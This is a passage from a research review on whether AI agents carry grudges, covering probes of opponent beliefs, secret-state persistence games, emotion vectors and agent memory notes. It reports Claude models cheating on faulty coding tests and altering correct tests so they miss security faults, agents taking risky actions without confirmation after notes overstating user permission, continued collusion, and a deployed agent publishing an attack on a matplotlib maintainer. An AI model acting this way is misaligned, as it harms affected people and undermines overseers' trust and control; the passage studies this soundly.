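In a small pilot, Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 its earlier outputs as notes. The results were mixed, and six games were too few to show a general benefit. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the notes contained only GPT-5.4's interpretations of evidence it could still read. Notes might matter more to an agent that can no longer see the history, but if they are as inaccurate as these belief reports, they could preserve a mistake.

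Given the exact rules by which the opponent learned, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had to infer both how the opponent learned and what it currently believed from at most nine past rounds. A predictor trained on other games against the same kinds of opponent had a forecast error of only 0.019, so the histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although that training gave the predictor an advantage.

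### Estimates in the text and estimates in the activations

The three studies seem to disagree about how closely a model's move follows its estimate of the opponent. Steering the activations had only a modest effect in the repeated game. In the reasoning traces, models with the right estimate usually chose the best move when that move depended on the opponent's type. GPT-5.4 readily acted on a correct belief given in its prompt.

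The difference may depend on whether the estimate appears in the text. Sobotka and colleagues told their models to answer with a single letter, so an estimate could influence the move only through the activations. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote down its view of the opponent before it decided. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probed estimate into the prompt, it strongly affected the models' choices too, though it did not reliably raise their payoffs. The studies used different models and games, so a firm answer would require testing the same model on the same game with and without written reasoning.

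If written estimates have more influence, an agent's own comments could sustain retaliation better than a silent reading of the log, even when the comments are less accurate. This would fit Monoli and colleagues' explanation for continued defection. It would not support their further claim that agents form no representation of their opponents, because the probes found one, at least for simple types. That representation is temporary, since the model computes it from the current prompt and, in the games with reasoning traces, had to recompute it for the next move.

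The estimates only partly meet the philosophical standards for belief described earlier. They are fairly accurate in simple cases, but they become less consistent with Bayes' rule as the log grows, and their effect on the move is uncertain. Sobotka and colleagues trained separate probes for different games and targets, so nobody yet knows whether a single probe would work across games.

None of the three studies deleted the record of a betrayal. A probe would make that experiment much more informative. Researchers could train one to distinguish hostile opponents from reciprocators, let an agent experience a real betrayal, and then delete the log but keep the agent's comments. If the probe still classified the opponent as hostile just before the next move, the comments would have been enough to restore the agent's estimate of its opponent. If that estimate returned to its starting level and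 the agent kept defecting anyway, the defection would more likely come from the agent's own pattern of moves or a general preference for defection.

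## Whether a model can hold an unwritten state across turns

An agent that rereads the log before each move can estimate its opponent's character from scratch, but it may not have to. Within one conversation, a transformer can use the activations it computed for earlier text. An agent that judged player B hostile in round 3 might therefore still use that judgment in round 8, even if it never wrote it down.

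### What earlier activations can carry

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that the activations a model stores for earlier text, called keys and values, can encode conclusions as well as the words themselves. In one example, a prompt gave the status "shipped", so the correct action was "deny". The model computed this answer while processing the prompt and stored it at punctuation marks and line breaks after the status. When the researchers updated only the activations for the status, the decision hardly changed, because the model relied on the activations at those later positions.

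An agent could store the unwritten belief "B is hostile" in the same way, at the end of the line about round 3. On a commercial service, deleting its evidence would also delete the belief, because the service recomputes later activations whenever earlier text changes.

Models can also use activations that don't match the text. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept to a model's activations during the first turn only, and the model could still detect the addition in the second turn. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model freely chose a topic for its answer. When researchers replaced its activations for the user's message with ones from a prompt that asked for a different topic, the model judged that someone else had written its answer.

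In these two experiments, the researchers supplied the extra content. A model cannot add a random choice of its own. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain that the preceding text and the weights completely determine the stored activations. Chance enters only when the software draws a token, and it affects later activations only through that token. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) makes the same point about saved activations, provided the computation is deterministic.

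A model can therefore recover a conclusion that follows from the text in its context. If three betrayals lead it to conclude that B is hostile, it can look that conclusion up or work it out again as long as the betrayals remain in its context. But a random private choice is lost unless some token records it. Two matches with exactly the same text leave the model in the same state, so it cannot represent B as hostile in only one of them.

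Some experimental designs remove this limit. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a separate internal state that changes after every observation and adapts the model's next prediction, even when the earlier observations are not in its context. Such a system could stay hostile after someone deleted the log, but ordinary deployed models don't work this way.

### A secret choice that no token records

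Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, so no run could contain a choice that differed from the others'. When Shkolnikov later asked what the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options.

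The models stuck reliably to a secret choice when it was written in the text. When the prompt gave number 8 as the secret choice, they assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9 percent. When Shkolnikov let a model pick at random and added its pick to the history, the model later preferred that pick about 99 percent of the time.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models played 20 questions with a secret word, and at several points the researchers asked the model for the word in a copy of the conversation. The answers changed over time, and the researchers interpreted this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model had never made a choice, and almost none when the text contained one. The changing answers in the 20 questions study may therefore have been new guesses rather than changes in a belief.

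The same caution applies to interviews with agents. If an agent says after a match that it stopped trusting B in round 3, it may have worked that out from the log when asked.

### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 17 models. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then inserted a fixed reply saying that the model had done so. Next they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on. They asked each question 200 times, always in a new conversation.

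Suppose a player really has a number in mind and answers honestly. The player says yes to a question about 7 only when the number is 7, so the probability of a yes equals the probability of having chosen 7. The player must have chosen one of the ten numbers, so the ten probabilities of a yes have to add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the rates were:

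| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5.5% | 5% | 20% | 60.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These add up to 1.085. Most models' totals were far from 1. Seven of the 17, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes to any number, and four more had totals within 0.05 of zero. The published total for o1-mini is −0.005, which must be a mistake because probabilities cannot have a negative sum. Besides GPT-4o, only two versions of Llama 3.1 came close to 1, the smallest with 0.98 and the largest with 1.195.

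A total near 1 does not prove that a model has a number in mind. A program that says yes to every question one time in ten also gets a total of 1, and it has chosen nothing. GPT-4o's total also depended heavily on the range of numbers:

| Range | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.18 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.08 | 0 |

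With three numbers to choose from, GPT-4o said yes to a guess 73 percent of the time on average. Its yes rates for all the numbers add up to close to 1 only for some ranges, which looks like coincidence.

The rates for individual numbers are more informative than the total. All the conversations had the same text up to the question, so any number GPT-4o held would have been the same in all of them. It should have said yes to that number every time and no to the other nine. It said yes to 7 in only 60.5 percent of conversations and to 6 in 20 percent, so it leaned towards 7 but held no fixed number.

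A total of zero is also ambiguous, since the rule assumes the model answers honestly, and a model might deny every guess because the user told it not to reveal the number. The test was also unfair to the reasoning models. The researchers had written the reply saying that the model had chosen a number, so these models had no turn of their own in which to choose one.

### Contradictions in longer games

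In a second game, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A program checked whether any of 60 objects still fitted all the answers. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average before it contradicted itself, and it completed 13.5 percent of its 200 games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions on average and contradicted itself in every game.

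Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a stable hidden object, but their controls point mainly to another cause. They gave GPT-4o the correct object rankings, the object it was supposed to have in mind, or both, and then repeated the game.

| Extra information | Questions before a contradiction | Games without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings | 55.3 | 3% |
| The object, repeated on every turn | 68.3 | 21% |
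| Both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

With both, GPT-4o had nothing to remember but still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games, so most of its failures must have come from poor comparisons. A game without contradictions would not prove that it held an object in mind either, because a model can stay consistent by checking its earlier answers.

The 17 models in this study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. In a newer test, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as the host. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. A program chose guesses consistent with all of ChatGPT's earlier answers.

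In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, which it then rejected. At the end of four games, it named a number that conflicted with most or all of its answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number. Scoring mistakes by ChatGPT could explain some of these conflicts, and Kocakir and Ugurdag did not check for them by running a comparison in which it could see its number. But careless scoring alone would not easily explain the game in which the number it named conflicted with all eight of its answers.

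They also simulated a host that never chooses a number. Before each answer, this host picks a random number that fits its earlier answers and scores the guess against it. It never contradicts itself, and games against it took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host, so nobody could tell from the games which host had chosen a number. Similarly, an agent that is consistently hostile to B for a whole match may be rebuilding that hostility from the log every round.

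### Branching a game of Hangman

In Hangman, one player, the host, thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a host who has only the visible conversation cannot play properly. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host should say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so a host with no other information must say yes with the same probability whichever word it was supposed to have chosen.

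To test models, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the other five, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the other four and had not already given the secret away. The researchers also ran a medical version, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness.

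Each percentage in the table comes from 50 games. In the "reasoning kept" condition, the program returned all of the model's hidden reasoning to the model on later turns. In the "notepad" condition, it had the model rewrite a short private note every turn.

| Model | Hangman: plain | Reasoning kept | Notepad | Illness: plain | Reasoning kept | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
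| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

The notepad works because it turns the secret into text. One saved example contained the word "planet", the letters guessed and the number of lives left. These notes usually took less than 100 tokens, while keeping the reasoning took about ten times as many. Without a notepad, Qwen3 32B often failed the illness game by revealing the illness during the conversation, so its low scores there don't show that it forgot the illness.

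Models did worse when updating the notepad was optional. Qwen3 32B then passed only 12 percent of Hangman games, compared with 92 percent when the program made it update the note every turn. Four existing memory systems for agents didn't help in Hangman either, scoring 14 percent or less. They saved what the conversation already contained, such as the guessed letters, and never received the unspoken word.

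### When a provider drops hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can write down a secret word in its hidden reasoning, but the choice lasts only if the service returns that reasoning to the model on the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, which displayed a summary of its reasoning. It chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A, the summary showed it working with "JUNGLE", and it answered no.

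According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the service discards the model's reasoning after each turn, but developers can now choose to keep it. Newer Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the service removed it for older models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps any reasoning between turns.

Suppose an agent concludes in its hidden reasoning in round 3 that B is a cheat and that it should defect until the end. If the service drops this reasoning, the agent loses its plan, but the log still shows the betrayal and the agent's own defection. In round 4 the agent may well reach the same conclusion again, and it will then appear to have kept to its plan. A plan that can't be inferred from the log, such as cooperating until round 10 and then taking revenge, would usually be lost.

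If the service keeps the reasoning, the plan survives as text that the other player never sees. This text then works like the reflections that some programs return to their agents, and an experimenter who wants to wipe the agent's record has to delete it too.

### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A lasting grudge might also be a mood that stays active in the model throughout a conversation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something like this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, such as "angry" or "calm". They then computed a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector, by averaging the model's activations while it processed that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all emotions.

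The vectors influence behaviour, sometimes without any visible sign. When the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating, it cheated about 70 percent of the time with the "desperate" vector strengthened and about 5 percent of the time with it weakened. In one example with the vector strengthened, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm. A hostile state could presumably also affect an agent's moves without appearing in its comments.

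But these vectors mostly track the current passage. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors track the character's emotions during the story and may return to tracking Claude's own when it ends.

Earlier text still affects how a model processes later text. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going really well in one version and really badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both. In the model's later layers, the difference persisted into the description of the party. It was largest near the start of that description and pronounced again just before the model's reply.

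Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a pattern that would constantly show a speaker's emotion, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in such dialogues. It was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, while chance was about 7 percent. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers conclude that if a constant emotional state exists, the model either represents it in a more complex form or leaves it implicit in the stored keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

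The model uses one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking now and another, almost unrelated set for those of the other speaker. Neither set is tied to Claude or to the user. When the speakers change turns, each set switches to the other person, and the same patterns appear in conversations between two invented people. The researchers found no patterns reserved for Claude's own emotions, but they could not rule them out.

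If resentment works like these emotions, the model would retrieve it when the offender came up again rather than maintain it as a constant mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in texts about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them, even just as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active while the other person's stayed low. An agent might likewise show no hostility for many rounds and become hostile again when B returned. It would still need the text about B, because deleting that text and recomputing the rest leaves attention nothing to retrieve.

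Hostility might also fade if other material interrupts the game. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly a model's earlier behaviour carries over into its later answers. Refusing requests carried over most and making things up carried over least, but the effect disappeared when the conversation was incoherent.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not test grudges. None of their experiments had a partner who cheated the model and later came back, and none deleted the record of an offence to see whether the anger remained. Their vectors would suit such a test. Researchers could compare the level of the "hostile" vector when the agent meets the partner who cheated it and when it meets a stranger, before and after deleting the record.

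## Agents that keep notes between sessions

The model keeps nothing between sessions, so an agent can bring its opinion of player B into a new session only if its program has saved text about B in a memory store.

Clawdbot's *AGENTS.md* shows how one works. It is a file of default instructions, in use in January 2026, for an agent program since renamed OpenClaw. The file tells the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that "mental notes" do not survive a restart. The agent then maintains its memory in four steps:

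1. Write: it records what happened in a file for that day.
2. Summarise: every few days, it rereads the daily files, copies the lessons worth keeping into a long-term file called MEMORY.md and removes outdated entries.
3. Retrieve: at the start of a session, it opens the files for today and yesterday and, in private chats with its owner, MEMORY.md. It can search for anything older.
4. Insert: the text of those files enters the model's context, where the model reads it like any other text.

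Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, describe the last two steps with a formula:

y = π([x; M_raw(x); M_cond(x)])

Here x is the new task, M_raw(x) the detailed records retrieved for it, M_cond(x) the condensed lessons, and y the output. The weights of the model, π, stay fixed and only the store changes, so the whole agent can distrust B for months although the model retains nothing about B between calls. A second agent running the same model with an empty store would treat B as a stranger.

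### How a summary becomes a grudge

Suppose B cheats a Clawdbot agent three times on Monday. The agent describes each incident in Monday's file and adds "B can't be trusted" to MEMORY.md. By Wednesday, it no longer opens Monday's file automatically, but it still reads that line at the start of every private session. If someone then deletes Monday's file, the line stays in MEMORY.md without the evidence for it. If the agent keeps treating B worse than a stranger because of that line, it has a grudge in the sense used here. The instructions also forbid loading MEMORY.md in group chats, so an agent that distrusts B in private might have no opinion of B in a group.

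A note that records a judgment without the evidence for it is hard to correct. The Bayesian agent described earlier stored a probability, so it could calculate how much to lower that probability after each cooperative move. An agent that reads "B can't be trusted" can't do this, because the note contains no probability or count of betrayals.

A summary can also leave out when an action is appropriate. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compares a note that includes this condition with one that records only the action. An agent that follows the second note exactly will act wrongly whenever the missing condition doesn't hold. For example, if B defects only in the last round of a ten-round match, an agent whose note reads "B defects in the last round" will defect once per match. If the note reads only "B defects", the agent will defect in all ten rounds, nine of them without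 cause.

### Poker players with and without notes

In *Readable Minds* (April 2026), Lin and Hou tested whether agents write such notes about opponents in poker. Three agents running Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas Hold'em against each other for 100 hands per session. In half of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes between hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

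A model scored the opponent descriptions in the notes from 0 to 5. Level 1 was a frequency ("folds 30%"), level 2 a character trait, level 3 a prediction of what the opponent would do in a certain situation, level 4 a plan based on such a prediction, and level 5 a view of what the opponent thought of the agent. The table shows the highest level reached in each session, averaged across sessions, the share of hands in which an agent bluffed based on a prediction that the opponent would fold, and how often the agents' opening moves matched a standard cautious strategy.

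| Notes | Strategy advice | Highest level | Bluffs based on a prediction | Match with cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 18.2% | 67% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 11.6% | 68% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| No | No | 0 | 0% | 78% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to model their opponents. The zero scores for agents without notes are much weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the scores were based on memory files, which those agents didn't have. Lin and Hou scored 2,950 snapshots, about as many as the ten sessions with notes would produce alone. Agents without notes still had information about the game in their context, and the probing experiments showed that a model can estimate an opponent's type without writing anything down.

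The instructions also differed. One group was invited to write files and the other was forbidden to, so the notes may result from the invitation to reflect on opponents rather than from being able to keep what was written. Lin and Hou acknowledge this and suggest adding agents that write reflections but cannot keep them. Even the prompt without strategy advice told agents to track their opponents, so their notes on opponents were hardly spontaneous.

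The agents' play provides better evidence that the notes mattered. After an agent first wrote down a label for an opponent, its play changed about twice as much as the play of agents without notes did at arbitrary points (0.51 against 0.27 on a combined measure). But this change was not significant in a second statistical test. The lower match with the cautious strategy is hard to interpret because, as Lin and Hou point out, good players enter far more hands in a three-player game than that strategy allows.

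Of the 56 labels in the notes, 55.4 percent correctly described the direction of the opponent's behaviour, which is no better than chance. The wording did tend to be stronger for opponents who differed more from the average. All three players were the same model, so there may have been few differences to detect. One note read "Doyle is a calling station—never call his river bets with one pair". (A calling station is a player who rarely folds.) The note gives a judgment and a rule but not the hands they were based on, so an agent that reads it later can't check whether the label is correct.

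Every session began with empty files, so the study shows what agents write about opponents during a match, but not whether an opponent's reputation carries over to the next one.

### Reputations carried from game to game

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studies agents that accumulate notes over many games of The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. Leaders propose teams for missions, everyone votes on each team, and an evil player on a mission can secretly make it fail. The good side needs three successful missions to win, but the evil side can still win after the third by guessing which good player is Merlin, who knows who is evil.

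The players were GPT-5.1 agents. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and each agent wrote an assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. In the next game, it received its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations.

The program assigned roles at random in every game, so Bob's being evil in the last game is no evidence that he is evil in this one. Knowing how Bob behaves when evil could still help an agent, but the agent would have no reason to avoid him just because he was evil before.

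In a series of 50 games with the same five names, Ellawela counted the words of praise each player had received by game 20. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana appeared on approved teams 150 times, 46 percent more than Bob and Eve, who appeared 103 times. Excluding the cases in which leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38 percent.

This fits the idea that reputations in the notes influenced the choice of teams, but Ellawela doesn't compare the result with a series of the same length without notes. The model might favour the name Alice even without them. Praise also depended on the role a player was assigned. The other agents called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after games in which she was evil. For Bob, the figures were 27 and 0. The agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles,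 so a player who happened to be good more often would have gained a better reputation without playing any differently.

The agents referred to the past when they argued about teams. Ellawela found 105 such references by searching for phrases such as "last game", "usually" and "previous", though some may refer to earlier missions in the same game. In game 23, Eve preferred a pair that "historically plays a bit more conservatively". In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil. An agent can therefore read a stored reputation and decide not to rely on it.

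It is unclear whether the notes helped. Ellawela also ran 60 games with notes and 60 without, using five to ten players. The reported percentages imply that the evil side won 40 games with notes and 48 without. Players on the good side may have used the notes to catch deception, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

### A program that remembers betrayals for the model

In poker and Avalon, the agents chose what to write. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the program selected the memories instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

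Each prompt showed what the opponent had announced and done in the last five turns. A separate list, the "betrayal memory", kept cases in which the opponent's action went far beyond its announcement and reached the nuclear level. These stayed in the prompt after the five turns had passed, each with a percentage that fell by about 15 percent per turn:

salience after n turns ≈ 0.85ⁿ

Payne's example list gives a betrayal from turn 7 a salience of 85 percent and one from turn 3 a salience of 52 percent, a slightly slower decline than the formula gives. Under the formula, a betrayal's salience would still be about 20 percent after ten turns. Payne based the design on Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moments.

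However, the fading exists only as a percentage in the prompt. The model can read the line about an old betrayal as easily as the line about a new one, and how much less weight it gives the old one depends on how it responds to the percentage.

A leader staying suspicious for ten turns in this simulation is therefore not evidence that a model holds on to grievances by itself. The program determined what counted as a betrayal, how long the entry lasted and how important it was rated. Each entry also includes the time of the betrayal, so the leader was still responding to a record of the offence. The design shows how easily a developer can build a lasting grievance into an agent, or limit one by giving the entry an expiry date.

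### Whether agents act on what they store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent often produces an output very similar to the stored output. Mistakes spread this way, because the agent repeats an old error and then stores the result as another example. Retaliation might persist in the same way if an agent retrieves a record of defecting against B, defects again and saves another record.

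Zhao and colleagues directly changed the contents of agents' memory. They tested four memory systems with a range of models on question answering, mathematics, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They emptied the detailed records, shuffled the steps in them, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

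Emptying or replacing the detailed records usually made the agents much less successful. Changing the lessons usually made little difference, even in a system that stored nothing else. In that system, removing the lessons reduced success on four sets of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect. The agents seem to have benefited more from having a block of advice in the prompt than from its content.

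Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. Many lessons were too vague to guide a decision, the models paid much more attention to the current task than to the lessons, and they could often answer factual questions without them. On one set of 100 questions, the score was 62 percent with intact memory and between 63 and 65 percent after every change to either kind of memory.

Applied to opponents, these results suggest that an agent would respond strongly to a log of B's defections but hardly at all to a note saying that B is a cheat. But success rates are a crude measure of influence, since a lesson could change how an agent acts without changing how often it succeeds. The contents of lessons did sometimes matter. In some web tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them, the lessons had drawn the agents away from the goal or led them to rely on outdated assumptions.

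### Notes that change unrelated decisions

Liang and colleagues found much stronger effects from agents' own notes. In their main experiment, a user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. A fresh session then loaded the note automatically and gave the agent a high-stakes task, in which it should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

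They also tested notes from other harmless conversations. In some, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, a user who had suffered because somebody let mistakes through asked for stricter feedback. In a third group, the agent had correctly updated outdated software tests. The table compares later behaviour with and without the notes.

| Later behaviour | Model | No memory | With its own note |
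|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a risky everyday action without asking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| Prefers the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Finds flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Cheats on coding tasks with faulty tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Cheats on the same tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation", although the user had said this during a single clean-up. Of 599 notes, 93 percent recorded broader permission than the user had given. The average gap was about two levels on a five-level scale, which ran from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people.

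Agents also went too far when they had the original conversation instead of a note. With transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took between 10 and 60 percent of the risky actions without checking. Notes usually had a larger effect than transcripts, and sometimes accounted for nearly all of it. After ten legitimate test repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes altered a correct test so that it no longer caught a security or data-handling fault. It did this in 82 percent of cases with its own notes, 1 percent with transcripts and 3 percent with no memory.

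This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that agents relied on detailed records and mostly ignored condensed lessons. The most likely explanation is that the notes had different purposes. The lessons in Zhao's study were advice on solving a task, which a capable model may not need. The notes in Liang's study recorded what a user wanted or how to handle a certain situation, which the model couldn't otherwise know. Liang and colleagues also measured the specific behaviour each note encouraged, not overall success.

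"Never cooperate with B" is closer to the second kind of note, so it could well have a strong effect. But neither study tested notes about an opponent, and GPT-5.4's notes about its opponents in hide-and-seek brought no clear benefit. The strict-feedback notes are the closest example of one bad experience harming innocent parties, since one user's complaint about careless praise led the agent to reject sound work. By analogy, an agent that B has cheated might write "other players exploit cooperation" and then punish strangers, which would be general distrust rather than a grudge against B.

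An experimenter cannot predict such effects just by reading the notes. Liang and colleagues found that broader notes did not consistently lead to riskier actions. The experimenter therefore has to run the agent with and without the note, and should also compare the note with the original record. In *Sticky Collusion*, agents often kept colluding after only part of a transcript was deleted, and a remaining note could preserve hostility in the same way.

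### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, a deployed agent with a memory store retaliated against Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

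The agent published its own account in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It wrote that Shambaugh had closed its proposal because the task was "intended for human contributors". It also wrote that it had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and posted a "takedown". It listed "Fight back" among its lessons and watching whether Shambaugh responded among its next steps. The post would work like a hostile note if the agent reread it in a later session, but nothing shows that the agent reread it.

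According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and supplied its SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down". It also includes instructions to call things out but not to be "an asshole". Under these instructions, the agent's files are its memory, and it may edit SOUL.md. The file doesn't mention Shambaugh.

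The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance and usually answered its reports with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". Clawdbot's default instructions required agents to ask before posting in public, but it isn't known whether Rathbun's copy still contained that rule. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably meaning "did not".

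The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator switched between several models from different companies. If the agent stayed combative across those switches, its files are a more likely cause than any one model's weights. But the operator did not say which model wrote the attack.

Activity data support the view that the agent acted on its own. The Shamblog reports that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote parts of SOUL.md and the agent changed others. The operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had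 appeared. No outsider has seen a history of the file or a log of the agent's prompts, and the operator could have invented the version of the file they supplied.

Even if the agent acted alone, the attack is weak evidence of a grudge. The agent reported that only two hours passed between its proposal and the attack, so the refusal was probably still in its context. It later published an apology and made no other attacks, although it left the original post online. A grudge would be more plausible if the agent had treated Shambaugh worse than other maintainers in a new session with no record of the refusal.

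The behaviour could have come from the line "Don't stand down", the model's general tendencies, other text the agent had read or an instruction by the operator. A single run can't show which of these was responsible, and the same agent might have accepted the refusal on another day. Someone with the original files could repeat the refusal hundreds of times in a closed test environment, with and without "Don't stand down" and with each of the models, and count how often the agent attacks.

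## What training stores in the weights about other players

Deleting an agent's notes, logs and earlier comments doesn't change its model's weights, so when the agent meets player B, it still has whatever expectations about other players the model learned in training.

### What a wiped agent falls back on

Training can teach a model general tendencies, such as forgiveness, and also different expectations for different kinds of player. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that models make different assumptions about human and artificial opponents. A belief about one particular opponent is narrower, because it doesn't apply to other players who resemble that opponent.

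A model's general tendencies can persist even when they lead to poor results. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, the highest-scoring players multiplied from one phase to the next, but no model remembered earlier matches. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even where this greatly lowered their scores, and in one tournament Google's Gemini eliminated them.

The starting point also depends on the prompt. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and all except GPT-4o, an old model, defected almost every time. But four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested always cooperated in the first round of a repeated match. An agent whose memory has been wiped might therefore open with either move, depending on whether its prompt mentions further rounds.

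Even the size of the payoffs can affect how models respond to instructions. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that when no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative.

### Pricing programs that learn while they play

Some simpler programs do change what they have stored with every move. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had such programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the total future profit from choosing each price in each situation. A situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225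 situations, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

Most of the time, the program picks the price with the highest entry, but early in training it often tries a random one. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]
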